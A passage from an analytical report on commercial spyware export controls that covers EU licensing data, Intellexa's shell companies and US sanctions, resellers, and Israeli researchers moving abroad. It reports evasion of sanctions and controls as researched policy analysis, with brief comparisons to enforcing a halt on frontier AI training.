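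The regulation requires the Commission to publish an annual report with information on export applications by item, member state and destination. But under the Commission's 2024 guidelines, states list the items in one table and the destinations in another. A reader can learn that someone applied to export spyware and that someone applied to export to Azerbaijan, but not whether these were the same application.

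The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these products that a combined table might identify them. This is a fair concern in a small country, where one line of data could identify a single company. But Human Rights Watch replies that the regulation calls for this information, and that the tables it obtained contained only totals and country codes. The Commission also warns in its guidelines that more detail could undercut states that refuse licences, presumably because competitors elsewhere would learn which customers were still looking for a supplier.

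In two cases the documents were detailed enough to connect a product to a destination. One was Bulgaria, which had listed its approvals as well as the applications. In 2022 it licensed exports of intrusion software, phone interception systems or both to Azerbaijan, where security researchers had already documented the authorities using such tools against journalists and activists. Between 2020 and 2023 Bulgaria also approved exports of surveillance technology to 20 other countries, including Uganda, Vietnam, Mexico and the UAE. The data do not include the exporters' names, and Human Rights Watch found no evidence that Circles had supplied Azerbaijan. The Bulgarian minister replied that the country had "zero tolerance for abuses", but would not discuss the exports to Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy.

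Human Rights Watch could infer that Poland had licensed the export of phone interception systems to Rwanda in 2023, because Poland had received applications for only one type of product and refused none. Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had examined the risk of human rights violations and had not identified any. If so, Poland met the EU's legal requirement to consider the risk, though a stricter authority could have refused the licence on the same record.

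In Sweden, the problem was gaps in what the controls covered. Sweden's export control authority gave the Commission only one of the four required tables for each year and reported no applications for 2023. Yet trade data show that the Swedish company MSAB exported tools for extracting data from phones to India that year. The authority explained that such tools may not count as surveillance items because they are not specially designed for covert use.

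### What EU states approved and refused

The EU-wide totals show that controls did stop some exports, at least from the country where the vendor applied. The table uses figures collected by Bromley and Maletta, and the column for all surveillance items adds up every category for which they found data.

| Year | Licences for intrusion-software systems | Licences for phone interception equipment | Licences for all surveillance items | Refusals |
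|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | 98 | 115 | No data |
| 2016 | 25 | 111 | 139 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 168 | 192 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | 127 | 160 | No data |
| 2019 | 8 | 31 | 44 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 24 | 37 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 96 | 115 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 (applications) | 216 (applications) | 288 (applications) | 37 |

Refusal figures by type of product are available only for 2017. That year, states refused 45 per cent of the applications they decided for intrusion-software systems and 11 per cent of those for phone interception equipment. Officials were evidently more cautious about spyware, or received more applications to export it to troubling destinations.

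In 2019 member states refused more surveillance exports than they approved. In 2024 they refused only about 4 per cent of the applications they decided. The Commission reports 330 licences and 20 refusals for 2023, and 293 licences and 13 refusals for 2024. Officials may have become more lenient, but vendors may also have stopped applying for sales they expected officials to refuse. Changes in which states report, and how, could also explain part of the fall. Only 14 states supplied surveillance data for 2022.

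The intrusion-software figures may include some security-testing tools. The totals leave out any export for which the vendor never sought a licence, such as FinFisher's alleged sale to Turkey, and any product that falls outside the technical definitions. States received no applications for forensic tools in 2024, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, although Bromley and Maletta found at least 15 companies in the EU that make them.

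The most serious gap in the evidence for estimating a leakage rate is that nobody has published what happened after a refusal. A customer turned down in one member state might have given up, or bought from a vendor in another member state or in Israel. EU governments share their denials and approvals, so they could investigate at least the sales that moved within the EU.

### The Commission's evaluation

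In June 2026 the Commission announced an overall evaluation of the regulation, meant to identify shortcomings and suggest improvements. It opened a public consultation in July, with a deadline of 15 October, and had published no findings by then. According to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026), the Commission said that the rules might need to change to meet new security threats while reducing the burden on businesses. These aims conflict for spyware, because requiring licences for transfers within the EU would give vendors more paperwork.

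## New names, shell companies and resellers

A vendor that finds a lenient licensing office in the EU can still end up on an American blacklist, which applies to it wherever it exports from. But the weakness of blacklists is that the Commerce Department and the Treasury have to name the companies they restrict, and a vendor can easily rename its company, register a second one or sell through somebody else's.

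### What a listing covers

American suppliers have to check their foreign customers against the Entity List. A listed company that changes its name remains restricted because it is the same legal entity, but a supplier that searches for the new name won't find it until the Commerce Department adds it. The listing does not cover a second company set up by the same owners, because that company is a different legal entity.

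Treasury sanctions are harder to escape in this way because they extend to companies that the target owns. DFRLab notes that they cover any company at least half owned by a sanctioned person or company, even if the Treasury has never named it. Banks that keep dealing with a sanctioned company risk penalties, so they have a reason to find out who owns their customers. A holding company makes the owner harder to identify, especially if it belongs to another holding company in a different country. A sanctioned owner can also transfer the shares to someone who is not under sanctions.

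A reseller buys the spyware and sells it under its own name, so the vendor does not have to appear in the customer's contract or payment. This does little to help a vendor on the Entity List, because the list does not restrict the vendor's sales. It could help more against Treasury sanctions, because a bank that would refuse a payment to the vendor may accept one to an unknown reseller.

A developer would gain little by changing its name if a halt prohibited frontier training itself, because the ban would still apply to it. A new name would help it evade the halt if states enforced it with a list of companies barred from buying AI chips.

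### Dilian's companies in Cyprus

Intellexa, the group investigators have documented best, has used new names, holding companies and resellers. Its founder, Tal Dilian, a former commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, set up business in Cyprus in 2008. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined leaked records from Cypriot financial firms and found that operating from Cyprus let Dilian sell spyware without approval from Israel's defence ministry, while he could still recruit hackers in Israel as they left the security services. On this account, Israel's export licensing rules, rather than a blacklist, helped determine where he put his business.

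Dilian's first surveillance company was Circles, which later became part of the same group as NSO. A corporate services firm arranged Circles' ownership through seven companies in the British Virgin Islands, which concealed who the owners were. Sara Hamou, one of the firm's lawyers, became Dilian's business partner and is now his ex-wife. She has sat on the boards of more than 20 companies tied to him.

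The leaked emails suggest that hiding ownership took little effort. In the summer of 2019, accountants told Hamou that Cypriot standards required her to disclose who owned one of Dilian's companies, or they would have to add a warning to an audit they were preparing. One of her executives asked whether they could leave the information out. "Of course you can," the accountant replied. The finished audit contained neither the information nor the warning.

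Hamou also helped other Israeli executives set up in Cyprus. In November 2018 she was trying to register a company called Maravilhas, which a colleague told a bank would specialise in "accessorizing and improving vehicles". One of its founders worked for NSO's group at the time. Maravilhas soon agreed to ship and install hardware for customers of one of the group's subsidiaries, and Hamou was a director of both companies. That month Maravilhas invoiced the subsidiary for $40,800 for a project in Singapore and more than $100,000 for one in the UAE.

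ICIJ suggests that arrangements like this one could help explain why NSO and the Cypriot government disagree about whether NSO exported from Cyprus, although the invoices do not show what Maravilhas installed. A lawyer for a French company allied with Intellexa described another way to keep a customer's name from officials. The lawyer wrote that the company did not have to declare the final user if surveillance equipment travelled with other goods and went through a third country first.

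### The van, the airport and the move to Greece

In 2019 Forbes profiled Dilian and what its headline called his "$9 Million WhatsApp Hacking Van". This was the van in the Cypriot scandal, which the European Parliament later criticised the authorities for mishandling. While upgrading the wireless network at Larnaca airport that summer and autumn, a company Dilian owned also installed three access points that took personal information from more than 9 million mobile devices.

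According to ICIJ, the revelations about the airport forced Dilian to move Intellexa's operations to Greece. Intellexa S.A., an Athens company, joined the group in 2020 and became its main channel for selling Predator. Some of the business stayed in Cyprus, where Hamou's consulting firm continued to charge Intellexa companies until 2021.

Dilian left Cyprus after a scandal about spying on people there. He moved Intellexa to Greece, where the government was willing to license the export of Predator to Madagascar. The company remained subject to EU export rules because both countries are in the EU. A blacklist did not cause the move, since the United States did not list any Intellexa company until 2023.

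### Who owned Predator

Cytrox, a company in North Macedonia, began developing Predator in 2017. The following year it was bought by WiSpear, a Cypriot company that Dilian had founded to intercept Wi-Fi signals. DFRLab traced WiSpear's owners. Aliada Group, a British Virgin Islands company in which Dilian held shares, took a majority stake in WiSpear in 2018. Miros, another British Virgin Islands company, bought Aliada in 2020. Later that year Thalestris, an Irish company with Hamou as its director, bought Miros. Anyone looking for the ultimate owner of Predator's developer therefore had to search registries in Cyprus, the British Virgin Islands and Ireland, as well as Hungary if the separate holding company there is included.

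Vendors also changed their names. WiSpear became Passitora, and in 2019 two Israeli companies with "Cytrox" in their names became Balinese and Peterbald.

Sophie in 't Veld of the European Parliament told ICIJ that the network was "like a smokescreen" to keep the group out of regulators' sight. There are other explanations for it. She has also accused the group of using Ireland to avoid tax. In 2020 Avi Rubinstein, a former business partner of Dilian's, sued in Tel Aviv, alleging that Dilian, Hamou and others had set up companies in seven places to "smuggle" assets out of an Intellexa company at his expense. The parties settled out of court, so no judge ruled on the allegation. The network was in place about three years before the first American listing, but a structure that hides assets from a business partner or a tax office will also hide them from a sanctions official.

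### The American listings

In July 2023 the Commerce Department listed four Intellexa companies for trafficking in exploits. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned the same four, along with Thalestris, Dilian and Hamou. This was the first time the United States had used sanctions of this kind against a spyware vendor. ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions* reported that in September the Treasury sanctioned five more people and Aliada Group, which it accused of enabling tens of millions of dollars of transactions.

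| Company | Country | Role | Entity List | Treasury sanctions by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellexa S.A. | Greece | Main seller of Predator | July 2023 | March 2024 |
| Cytrox AD | North Macedonia | Original developer of Predator | July 2023 | March 2024 |
| Cytrox Holdings | Hungary | Holding company for Cytrox AD | July 2023 | March 2024 |
| Intellexa Limited | Ireland | Holding company for Intellexa S.A. | July 2023 | March 2024 |
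| Thalestris | Ireland | Parent company | Not in the 2023 round | March 2024 |
| Aliada Group | British Virgin Islands | Majority owner of WiSpear from 2018 | Not in the 2023 round | September 2024 |
| Intellexa Limited | British Virgin Islands | Second holding company for Intellexa S.A. | Not in the 2023 round | Not in the 2024 rounds |
| Passitora (formerly WiSpear) | Cyprus | Wi-Fi interception | Not in the 2023 round | Not in the 2024 rounds |
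| Balinese and Peterbald | Israel | Holding companies for Cytrox AD | Not in the 2023 round | Not in the 2024 rounds |
| Senpai Technologies | Israel | Analysis of data from infected phones | Not in the 2023 round | Not in the 2024 rounds |

Two companies in the group are called Intellexa Limited, and the United States has listed only the Irish one. A supplier or bank with a customer of that name has to check the customer's country to know whether it is the listed company.

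The ownership rule may cover some of the companies the Treasury did not name. If Thalestris still owned at least half of Miros in March 2024, and Miros at least half of Aliada, the sanctions on Thalestris already applied to Aliada, and possibly to Passitora below it. Naming Aliada in September would then have had little legal effect, but it let banks find Aliada with a simple search instead of reconstructing a chain of companies in Ireland and the British Virgin Islands.

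American officials said in September 2024 that the group had kept selling spyware after the March sanctions. The sanctions added in September were therefore partly an attempt to catch up with it.

### Predator after the sanctions

Intellexa seemed to become less active after the 2024 sanctions, according to ICIJ (2025). But in June 2025 the Insikt Group, a research team at the security company Recorded Future, reported a "resurgence". Predator appeared to be running in more than a dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and its operators had found new ways to avoid detection. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* reported later findings by Recorded Future that use of Predator seemed to have slowed in 2025 but was continuing in several countries, including Iraq and probably Pakistan.

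The effect of the sanctions is hard to estimate from these findings. Researchers find Predator largely by recognising the web domains and other infrastructure that its operators use. Fewer sightings could mean fewer customers or better concealment, and Recorded Future warned that new domain naming patterns might be hiding some activity. Continued use does not prove new sales, because a government may have bought its system before March 2024. The evidence is consistent with Predator losing some business, but the sanctions did not shut it down.

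Companies around the group kept changing directors and owners. Cytrox's registered director was at one time a 70-year-old pensioner in a Czech village, who told a visiting reporter that she had never heard of the company. A Polish woman in her twenties replaced her. In June 2024, a businessman linked to the new director set up a company in Portugal, three months after the Treasury sanctioned Dilian. The Portuguese company then bought a Cypriot company from Dilian.

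ICIJ presented no evidence that the Portuguese company deals in spyware, and the businessman did not answer its questions. The purchase still shows a limit of American sanctions. The EU has not sanctioned Intellexa, so the people the Treasury named could keep living and doing business there.

### Three people come off the list

In December 2025 the Treasury removed Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi from its sanctions list, according to The Hacker News' *US Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Three* (2025). The Treasury had sanctioned Harpaz as a top executive of the group and Gambazzi as the owner of a company that held distribution rights to Predator. It said it was responding to a petition for reconsideration. Satter reported for Reuters that it also said all three had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa. Dilian remained on the list.

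If the three really did leave, sanctions gave them a personal reason to quit, which listing a company cannot do. Hamou would be a serious loss to Dilian because she had run much of his corporate network. But the Treasury did not publish its evidence, and Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, told The Record that the public deserved to see proof that the three had stopped working with the companies.

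The removals also affect which companies the ownership rule covers. Dilian and Hamou jointly owned Lusata Investments, a Cypriot company with more than $2.6 million in assets, until she became its sole owner in 2023. While both were under sanctions, it made no difference in American law which of them owned it. If she still owns Lusata, her ownership no longer brings it under sanctions, although it would still be covered if Dilian secretly held at least half.

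### The Greek trial

On 26 February 2026, two months after the Treasury removed Hamou from its list, an Athens court convicted her, Dilian, the Intellexa executive Felix Bitzios and the Greek businessman Yiannis Lavranos. The court found them guilty of unlawfully accessing information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data systems, according to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026). The case grew out of the discovery in 2022 that the Greek intelligence service had used Predator against dozens of people, including journalists and politicians.

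The court sentenced each of the four to 126 years and eight months but suspended the sentences pending an appeal, as Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) reported. They could serve at most eight years, and all four deny the charges, according to ThePrint. The court also asked prosecutors to investigate possible further crimes, including espionage.

Lavranos's part in the case shows how an intermediary company can obscure who bought a product. He owned the private Greek security firm that purchased Predator, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026). In July 2024 Greece's Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials of wrongdoing. Dilian has since said in an Israeli court filing that he sold the system to the Greek authorities. In July 2026 a lawyer for some of the victims cited the filing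 in a petition to reopen the case against officials, which prosecutors had shelved, according to Carassava's *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (2026).

The petition has not yet led to a trial of any official. In November 2026 the Supreme Court prosecutor's office shelved an espionage complaint from a member of the intelligence service (Κοντοπούλου, *Υποκλοπές*, 2026). The four convictions are not final. The appeal had not taken place by early December, when Dnews' *Σε απεργία «ποντάρει» το Μαξίμου για τη δίκη των υποκλοπών* (2026) reported talk that a strike might delay it.

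Eight victims have also sued Intellexa S.A. and people they believe to be linked to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). The hearing is due on 7 April 2027, according to News.gr's *Υποκλοπές* (2026). Suing individuals too gives the victims someone to pursue if the company has no money.

### Candiru and the habit of renaming

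Intellexa had renamed several of its companies before any government blacklisted it. Candiru is a clearer test of whether blacklists cause renaming. It started in 2014 and changed its name four times between 2016 and 2020, before the Commerce Department blacklisted it in November 2021. It became DF Associates, then Grindavik Solutions, Taveta and Saito Tech. The Atlantic Council found that its corporate structure stayed the same throughout.

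Candiru changed its name four times, all before the Commerce Department listed it. The Atlantic Council's data, which run to 2023, show no further changes after the listing, which suggests that the listing did not push the company to rename itself. Two years is a short time, though, and Candiru had less to gain from another name because the department had listed its old names too. Still, Candiru was clearly in the habit of renaming itself well before a blacklist could have been the reason.

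Other vendors changed their names after bad publicity. In 2017 Google identified an Israeli company, Equus Technologies, as the developer of the Lipizzan spyware. Equus began to lose customers, and by 2018 it was called MerlinX. The parent company of Appin, an Indian vendor, began changing its name in 2014, first to Mobile Online Order Management, then to Chemieast Engineering and finally to Sunkissed Organic Farms.

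Most vendors keep their names. In the Atlantic Council's sample, 14.3 per cent of vendors (7 of 49) had changed theirs, compared with 34.4 per cent of holding companies (11 of 32). One likely reason is that a vendor's name helps it win customers, while a holding company has no customers and loses nothing by changing its name. The study also gives an average of 1.4 name changes per entity, but this must cover only those that changed their names, because about 90 per cent of the companies and other organisations in the sample never did.

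The sample covers 1992 to 2023, but the United States did not list a spyware vendor until late 2021, so most of the recorded changes were probably unrelated to an American listing. Such changes can still weaken a listing, because officials have to find a company's current name before they can list it, and suppliers have to recognise the company afterwards.

### Resellers and brokers

*Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), written for the Atlantic Council, examines the intermediaries in this trade. It draws on discussions in late 2025 with people from hacking companies, security researchers and intermediaries, all anonymous, and on leaked documents and press reports. It distinguishes between brokers and resellers. A broker typically buys a single component, such as an exploit, from a researcher and sells it on. A reseller obtains the rights to a finished product and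 often adds training or technical support. Either can be an independent business or belong to the vendor. QuaDream, for example, told a court that InReach effectively belonged to it.

Their example of a chain of intermediaries involves Intellexa. In 2021 Bangladesh acquired surveillance technology from Passitora, formerly WiSpear. Passitora had sold it to the broker, Toru Group, a Swiss company that operated out of the British Virgin Islands and had no obvious connection to Dilian.

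Bangladesh had its own reasons for buying indirectly, since it bans direct trade with Israel. In 2018 it had used resellers in Hungary and Thailand to get Israeli-made surveillance equipment. Buying from an Israeli founder's company might have been politically awkward even if the company was registered in Cyprus. The United States had not listed any Intellexa company at the time of the 2021 sale, so Passitora cannot have used Toru to get around an American listing. But the same route would still have been available after the American listings of 2023 and 2024, which included neither Passitora nor Toru.

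Ten resellers helped NSO sell Pegasus to governments. Mexican resellers wrote vague, misleading contracts that hid both the product and its maker, so an auditor reading one would not know there was a vendor to check against a blacklist.

People in the trade told Roberts and colleagues that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 per cent to the price of an exploit. At that rate, three brokers would raise the price by a third to a half. Resellers of complete systems may add far more in absolute terms. MATIC, for example, added nearly $1.5 million when it sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau. If a blacklist forces a vendor to use more intermediaries, it may reduce sales to poorer governments without stopping sales to richer ones. This effect is only plausible, because the study does not count how many sales went through intermediaries before and after any listing.

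### Making vendors disclose their suppliers and investors

In 2024 the Atlantic Council proposed requiring companies that bid for government hacking contracts to name their suppliers, investors and parent companies, so that officials could check the names against the blacklists before signing. It wanted the United States and at least the 16 other governments that had then signed the joint statement on commercial spyware to adopt the rule together, so that no government would fear that vendors would take their business elsewhere. Roberts and colleagues would extend the rule to brokers and resellers, which would also have to disclose their subcontractors.

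A rule of this kind would have helped with a supplier like Passitora, whose former name and owners connect it to Dilian. But it gives governments influence only over vendors that want their contracts. Intellexa's customers have included Egyptian intelligence and a Sudanese paramilitary group, and neither is likely to ask a supplier for a list of its investors.

The Atlantic Council also wants governments to improve their company registries, which anyone can consult regardless of who is buying the spyware. The Czech registry already records a company's past names, investors and senior executives. The Israeli and Indian registries contain little more than the current name, address, registration number and date of incorporation, so they are little help in tracking a company like Candiru, which changed its name four times. Because a company can still name a director who knows nothing about it,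 as Cytrox did, the Atlantic Council also wants governments to verify the information they collect.

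## Moving staff and know-how

When a spyware vendor closes, its researchers can join or start a company in another country and build a similar product there. Licensing rules for software exports do not stop them from leaving, and company registries record owners and directors but not what engineers know.

### Why a small team is enough

According to Globes' *Export controls strangling Israel's cyberattack industry* (April 2022), vendors divide their know-how into two parts. One is information about vulnerabilities, the flaws that exploits use. The other is the attack system that enters the phone and copies its data. Information about vulnerabilities goes out of date quickly, because an exploit can stop working once the phone's maker fixes the flaw. A vendor therefore depends on researchers who can keep finding new flaws.

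Few people can do this work. Calcalist, another Israeli business newspaper, quotes an estimate that only about 5 per cent of the development staff at an ordinary cybersecurity company know how to break into systems as a hacker would. Spyware vendors employ more of these specialists, but still not many. Candiru had 30 researchers before it was blacklisted. Industry sources say that a vulnerability researcher abroad can earn a million dollars a year. Vulnerability researchers need little equipment, whereas AI researchers would need enormous computing power to resume frontier training in another country.

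Founders also often start more than one company. In the Atlantic Council's sample, founders of vendors and suppliers were involved in 2.2 companies on average. Two former NSO employees founded Interionet, which develops malware for internet routers, in 2015, and two others helped found QuaDream in 2016. In India, a former employee of Appin registered another hacking company, BellTroX, in 2013.

All three companies opened in the country where their founders had already worked, so the average of 2.2 doesn't measure movement across borders. It may also not represent the wider market, because the sample includes only companies that public sources connect to spyware. Founders don't always stay in the business, either. By 2024, NSO's co-founder Shalev Hulio was at a company called Dream and helping to lead an Israeli institute for AI research and training, according to The Intercept (2024).

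### What the law says about know-how

The Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007) regulates transfers of defence know-how and defence services as well as exports of defence equipment. iHLS's *Technology transfer*, an Israeli trade press article, explains that passing technological know-how to a foreign national counts as an export, so an Israeli engineer who sends design notes to a foreign employer may need a licence.

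The law is much less useful once an engineer has left Israel. The ministry's guidance on the *Defense Export Control Law* addresses people who engage in defence exports "while operating from Israel". An emigrant who finds a new iPhone flaw while working in Singapore has not obviously exported anything from Israel. Using an attack method learned at an Israeli company is less clearly legal, but officials would struggle to prove where the engineer learned it.

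Globes reported that Israeli owners can close a company and reopen abroad, but would have to give up the intellectual property developed in Israel. They would probably lose more by giving up the attack system, which they would have to write again, than by giving up exploits that would soon have expired anyway. Globes also suggested that Israelis might set up companies that only look for vulnerabilities, and could in theory sell them abroad without supervision. This seems to conflict with its statement that companies under the ministry's supervision need a permit to export vulnerabilities.

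The EU also regulates technical assistance, which includes training, advice and passing on "working knowledge or skills", even by telephone, according to Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual Use Regulation Enters into Force*. But like the rule on EU brokers, this rule applies only if the person giving the help knows, or an authority has told them, that it serves a purpose in the older catch-all clauses. ESU ULiège's *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance*, written for university laboratories, applies this condition to every case it considers. Teaching foreign engineers to write spyware for an ordinary police force would generally need no licence under this rule, but emailing them controlled source code from the EU would still need one.

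### Israel's shorter list

Israel is the best case for studying how tighter rules affect staff, because it had a large industry and changed its policy suddenly. In November 2021, the same month the United States blacklisted NSO and Candiru, Israel cut its list of countries eligible for easier spyware exports from 102 to 37, according to The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries*. Globes later gave the new number as 38. The published list included the United States, Britain, Japan, India and every EU member except Hungary and Poland. It left out the Gulf states and all of Africa and Latin America.

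The Record reported that vendors could sell freely to the countries on the list. Globes described the advantage more narrowly, as an exemption from the marketing licence that vendors otherwise need before they start selling. Vendors could still apply for permission to sell to other countries. Kogosowski (2021) reported in *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy* that the ministry also rewrote the declaration a customer government must sign before a vendor can get an export licence.

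By April 2022 executives were complaining that the ministry approved almost nothing outside the list. They told Globes that reviews meant to take about 45 days took months, and that officials gave no reasons for refusals and cancelled some existing permits early. "An entire industry is being starved," one said. A year later Globes reported that officials had refused sales to countries including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Poland, Argentina and India, even though India was on the published list.

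Nearly all these complaints came from anonymous executives who wanted the government to relent. One told Globes that "within five minutes you can open a company abroad", which also put pressure on the ministry. The ministry confirmed that it had tightened supervision and said it was considering special assistance for the industry, but did not say how many licences it had refused.

### The companies that closed

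In Calcalist's *Is Israeli spyware a dying sector?* (April 2023), an industry source said that eighteen Israeli companies applied to market spyware or related products abroad in 2021, and only six in 2022. Some companies left the business without closing. KELA moved into defensive intelligence, and Cyberbit now concentrates on cyber defence.

| Company | What happened | When | Reasons that sources gave |
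|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | Closed | Early 2022 | None specific to the company |
| Nemesis | Closed | April 2022 | Refused and delayed licences for South America and Africa |
| Ace Labs, part of Cognyte | Closed and laid off dozens | June 2022 | None specific to the company |
| NSO Group | Laid off 150 people | August 2022 | Export limits and American pressure |
| Candiru | Lost 12 of its 30 researchers | After November 2021 | A continuing crisis since its blacklisting |
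| QuaDream | Closed | April 2023 | Export limits, then public exposure |

QuaDream is the clearest case of a vendor losing its market. Calcalist's sources said it sold mainly to Arab and African countries. When the NSO scandal broke in July 2021, QuaDream saw a chance to win NSO's customers and sent a sales team to Morocco within days. A few months later, Israel shortened its list of countries approved for cyber exports.

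In its defence against a former employee's claim in a labour court, QuaDream blamed the new policy for "a severe financial crisis in the entire industry", though it had an interest in attributing its layoffs to the government. It also mentioned a serious business setback in November 2022, which it did not explain. When it closed, it had 40 employees according to Globes, or 35 according to Calcalist, which put its peak at about 70.

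QuaDream closed days after Citizen Lab and Microsoft exposed its spyware in April 2023. An industry source told Calcalist that its managers "decided it was an excellent reason to shut down before the company was blacklisted". The export limits had probably weakened the company so much that it closed after one damaging report.

The smaller closures are harder to explain. One of Calcalist's sources warned against blaming export approvals alone, because those companies had never been very successful and had internal conflicts. Another, who had attended meetings at the defence ministry, said companies there complained that they could not survive without permits. "Everyone was talking about moving abroad," the source added.

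Paragon Solutions, another Israeli vendor, chose to sell only to democracies in Western Europe and North America. In April 2023 it still had about 200 employees and an estimated 15 customers, reportedly including the US Drug Enforcement Administration. A vendor could therefore survive Israel's new policy if its customers were on the list. But vendors that had never sold to Western democracies would have struggled to do the same, since Calcalist's sources described that market as more heavily regulated and increasingly hard to enter.

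### Where the staff went

Globes reported in April 2023 that dozens of spyware developers and vulnerability researchers were believed to have left Israel over the previous couple of years, for Greece, Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore and the UAE. It also named DarkMatter, a UAE group that employed Israelis in Dubai and Cyprus. Some of the emigrants may have left before the November 2021 policy. Globes' sources also attributed part of the emigration to the Israeli government's unrelated plan to overhaul the courts.

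Candiru is the only company for which the sources give the share of researchers who took jobs abroad. Most of the 12 researchers who left it joined foreign companies, so the share is at least 7 of its original 30, or 23 per cent. This is not a leakage rate, because nobody has reported whether they then produced as much as they had in Israel, or whether they would have left anyway. Candiru was also on the American blacklist, so its losses can't be attributed to Israel's export policy alone.

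No similar figure exists for QuaDream's employees. Calcalist thought it very likely that staff of the closed companies had gone to work abroad and that some companies had simply transferred their activity, but it did not name a company that had done so. Globes' sources warned that know-how would pass through Singapore and the UAE to China and Iran. They gave no example, and the warning suited vendors who wanted Israel to approve more exports.

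Emigration could make spyware more dangerous even if the total amount fell. Calcalist reports that vendors exporting from Israel build their systems so that customers cannot use them against targets in Israel or the United States. A team working for a foreign company might not have to include this limit.

### Barcelona

In late 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz described Barcelona as the European capital of offensive hacking, according to La Marea's *'Hackers' israelíes especializados en 'software' espía se trasladan a Barcelona, según 'Haaretz'* (2024). An industry executive told Haaretz that half of the roughly six elite groups of Israeli offensive hacking researchers had moved to Spain. That would be only about three teams, two of which La Marea describes.

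One team came from Singapore in the autumn of 2024. Its members had left BlueOcean, a company there owned by a former Israeli air force officer, and specialised in finding smartphone flaws that allow spyware to be installed remotely. The other team had moved to Spain more than a year earlier to help found Defense Prime. Its leader was NSO's first researcher and had helped develop the original versions of Pegasus. Haaretz had earlier reported that Defense Prime recruited from Israeli vendors, a Singapore company and an Israeli defence body, and discussed buying assets from QuaDream.

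Moving from Singapore to Barcelona gave the BlueOcean team a base from which to supply other EU governments, usually without an export licence. The team had already left Israel, so a desire to leave cannot explain the move. Israeli export rules could still have played a part, because BlueOcean was on Calcalist's 2023 list of companies that needed the ministry's approval. Spain's rules were not obviously weaker than Singapore's, since both countries apply essentially the same control list.

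Living conditions probably mattered too. A source in the business told the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) that companies came for "affordable living conditions and little government oversight". The source added that the situation in Israel had changed, but gave no details. The war in Gaza may have encouraged some people to leave after October 2023, but Haaretz had already reported on Defense Prime before the war began.

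The cluster has since become more visible. In January 2026 Epsilon, a Barcelona company that looks for vulnerabilities, held a private industry event and advertised it with the promise of "sun, prawns, and spyware". Its website named Epsilon and nine other companies, including Obliviate, which has offices in Barcelona and Israel, and Radiant, a Tel Aviv company that employs several former NSO researchers. Epsilon's founder, Jeremy Fetiveau, had worked as a researcher for large American companies, so the city does not attract only Israelis.

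The Catalan cybersecurity agency, the city council and the Catalan police told Ara that they had not known about the event. This fits the claim of little oversight, although none of them is responsible for export licensing. Novact (2026), a campaign group, describes the city as a landing place for Israeli companies and blames weak public oversight and fragmented regulation.

### Exploit brokers in Russia and the UAE

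Know-how can also leave a country while the person who has it stays in the same job. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight exploit components from his employer, Trenchant, and sold them to a Russian broker. Trenchant is a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris and sells hacking tools only to the United States and its allies. Williams had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, and he became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

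Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* describes how the sales worked. Williams copied code from Trenchant's isolated networks in Washington and Sydney onto a portable drive, moved it to his own computer, removed details that identified him or the company, and sent it to the broker. He signed a separate contract for each tool under the name John Taylor. Together the contracts promised more than $4 million, plus extra payments if a tool kept working. The broker was also paying for his continuing work. In one case Williams agreed to provide support for at least three months at $10,000 a month.

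Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, and put Williams in charge of the employee running the internal inquiry. Williams sold another exploit in June 2025, days before an interview with the FBI, and pleaded guilty that October. In February 2026 a court in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted that the thefts had cost Trenchant $35 million.

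The broker was Operation Zero, a St Petersburg company founded in 2021 and owned by Sergey Zelenyuk. The Treasury says the company offered million-dollar rewards for exploits in American software, recruited hackers through social media and marketed its products to customers outside NATO (Hansen, *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*). It also says the company resold the Trenchant tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams could not control who received his code after he sold it, and he had himself noticed a South Korean broker using some of it.

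On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and five associated people and companies. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), the official listing, includes two companies with addresses in Dubai. Zelenyuk set up one of them, Special Technology Services, in December 2024. The other, Advance Security Solutions, dates from 2025 and also has an address in Uzbekistan. The Treasury says Zelenyuk's associate Azizjon Mamashoyev runs it.

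According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Zelenyuk set up Special Technology Services to do business in Asia and the Middle East, and probably also to get around American sanctions on Russian bank accounts. If so, financial sanctions on Russia, rather than controls on exploits, helped cause the move to Dubai. Only a legal entity is known to have moved, since the listing still gives Zelenyuk's address as St Petersburg.

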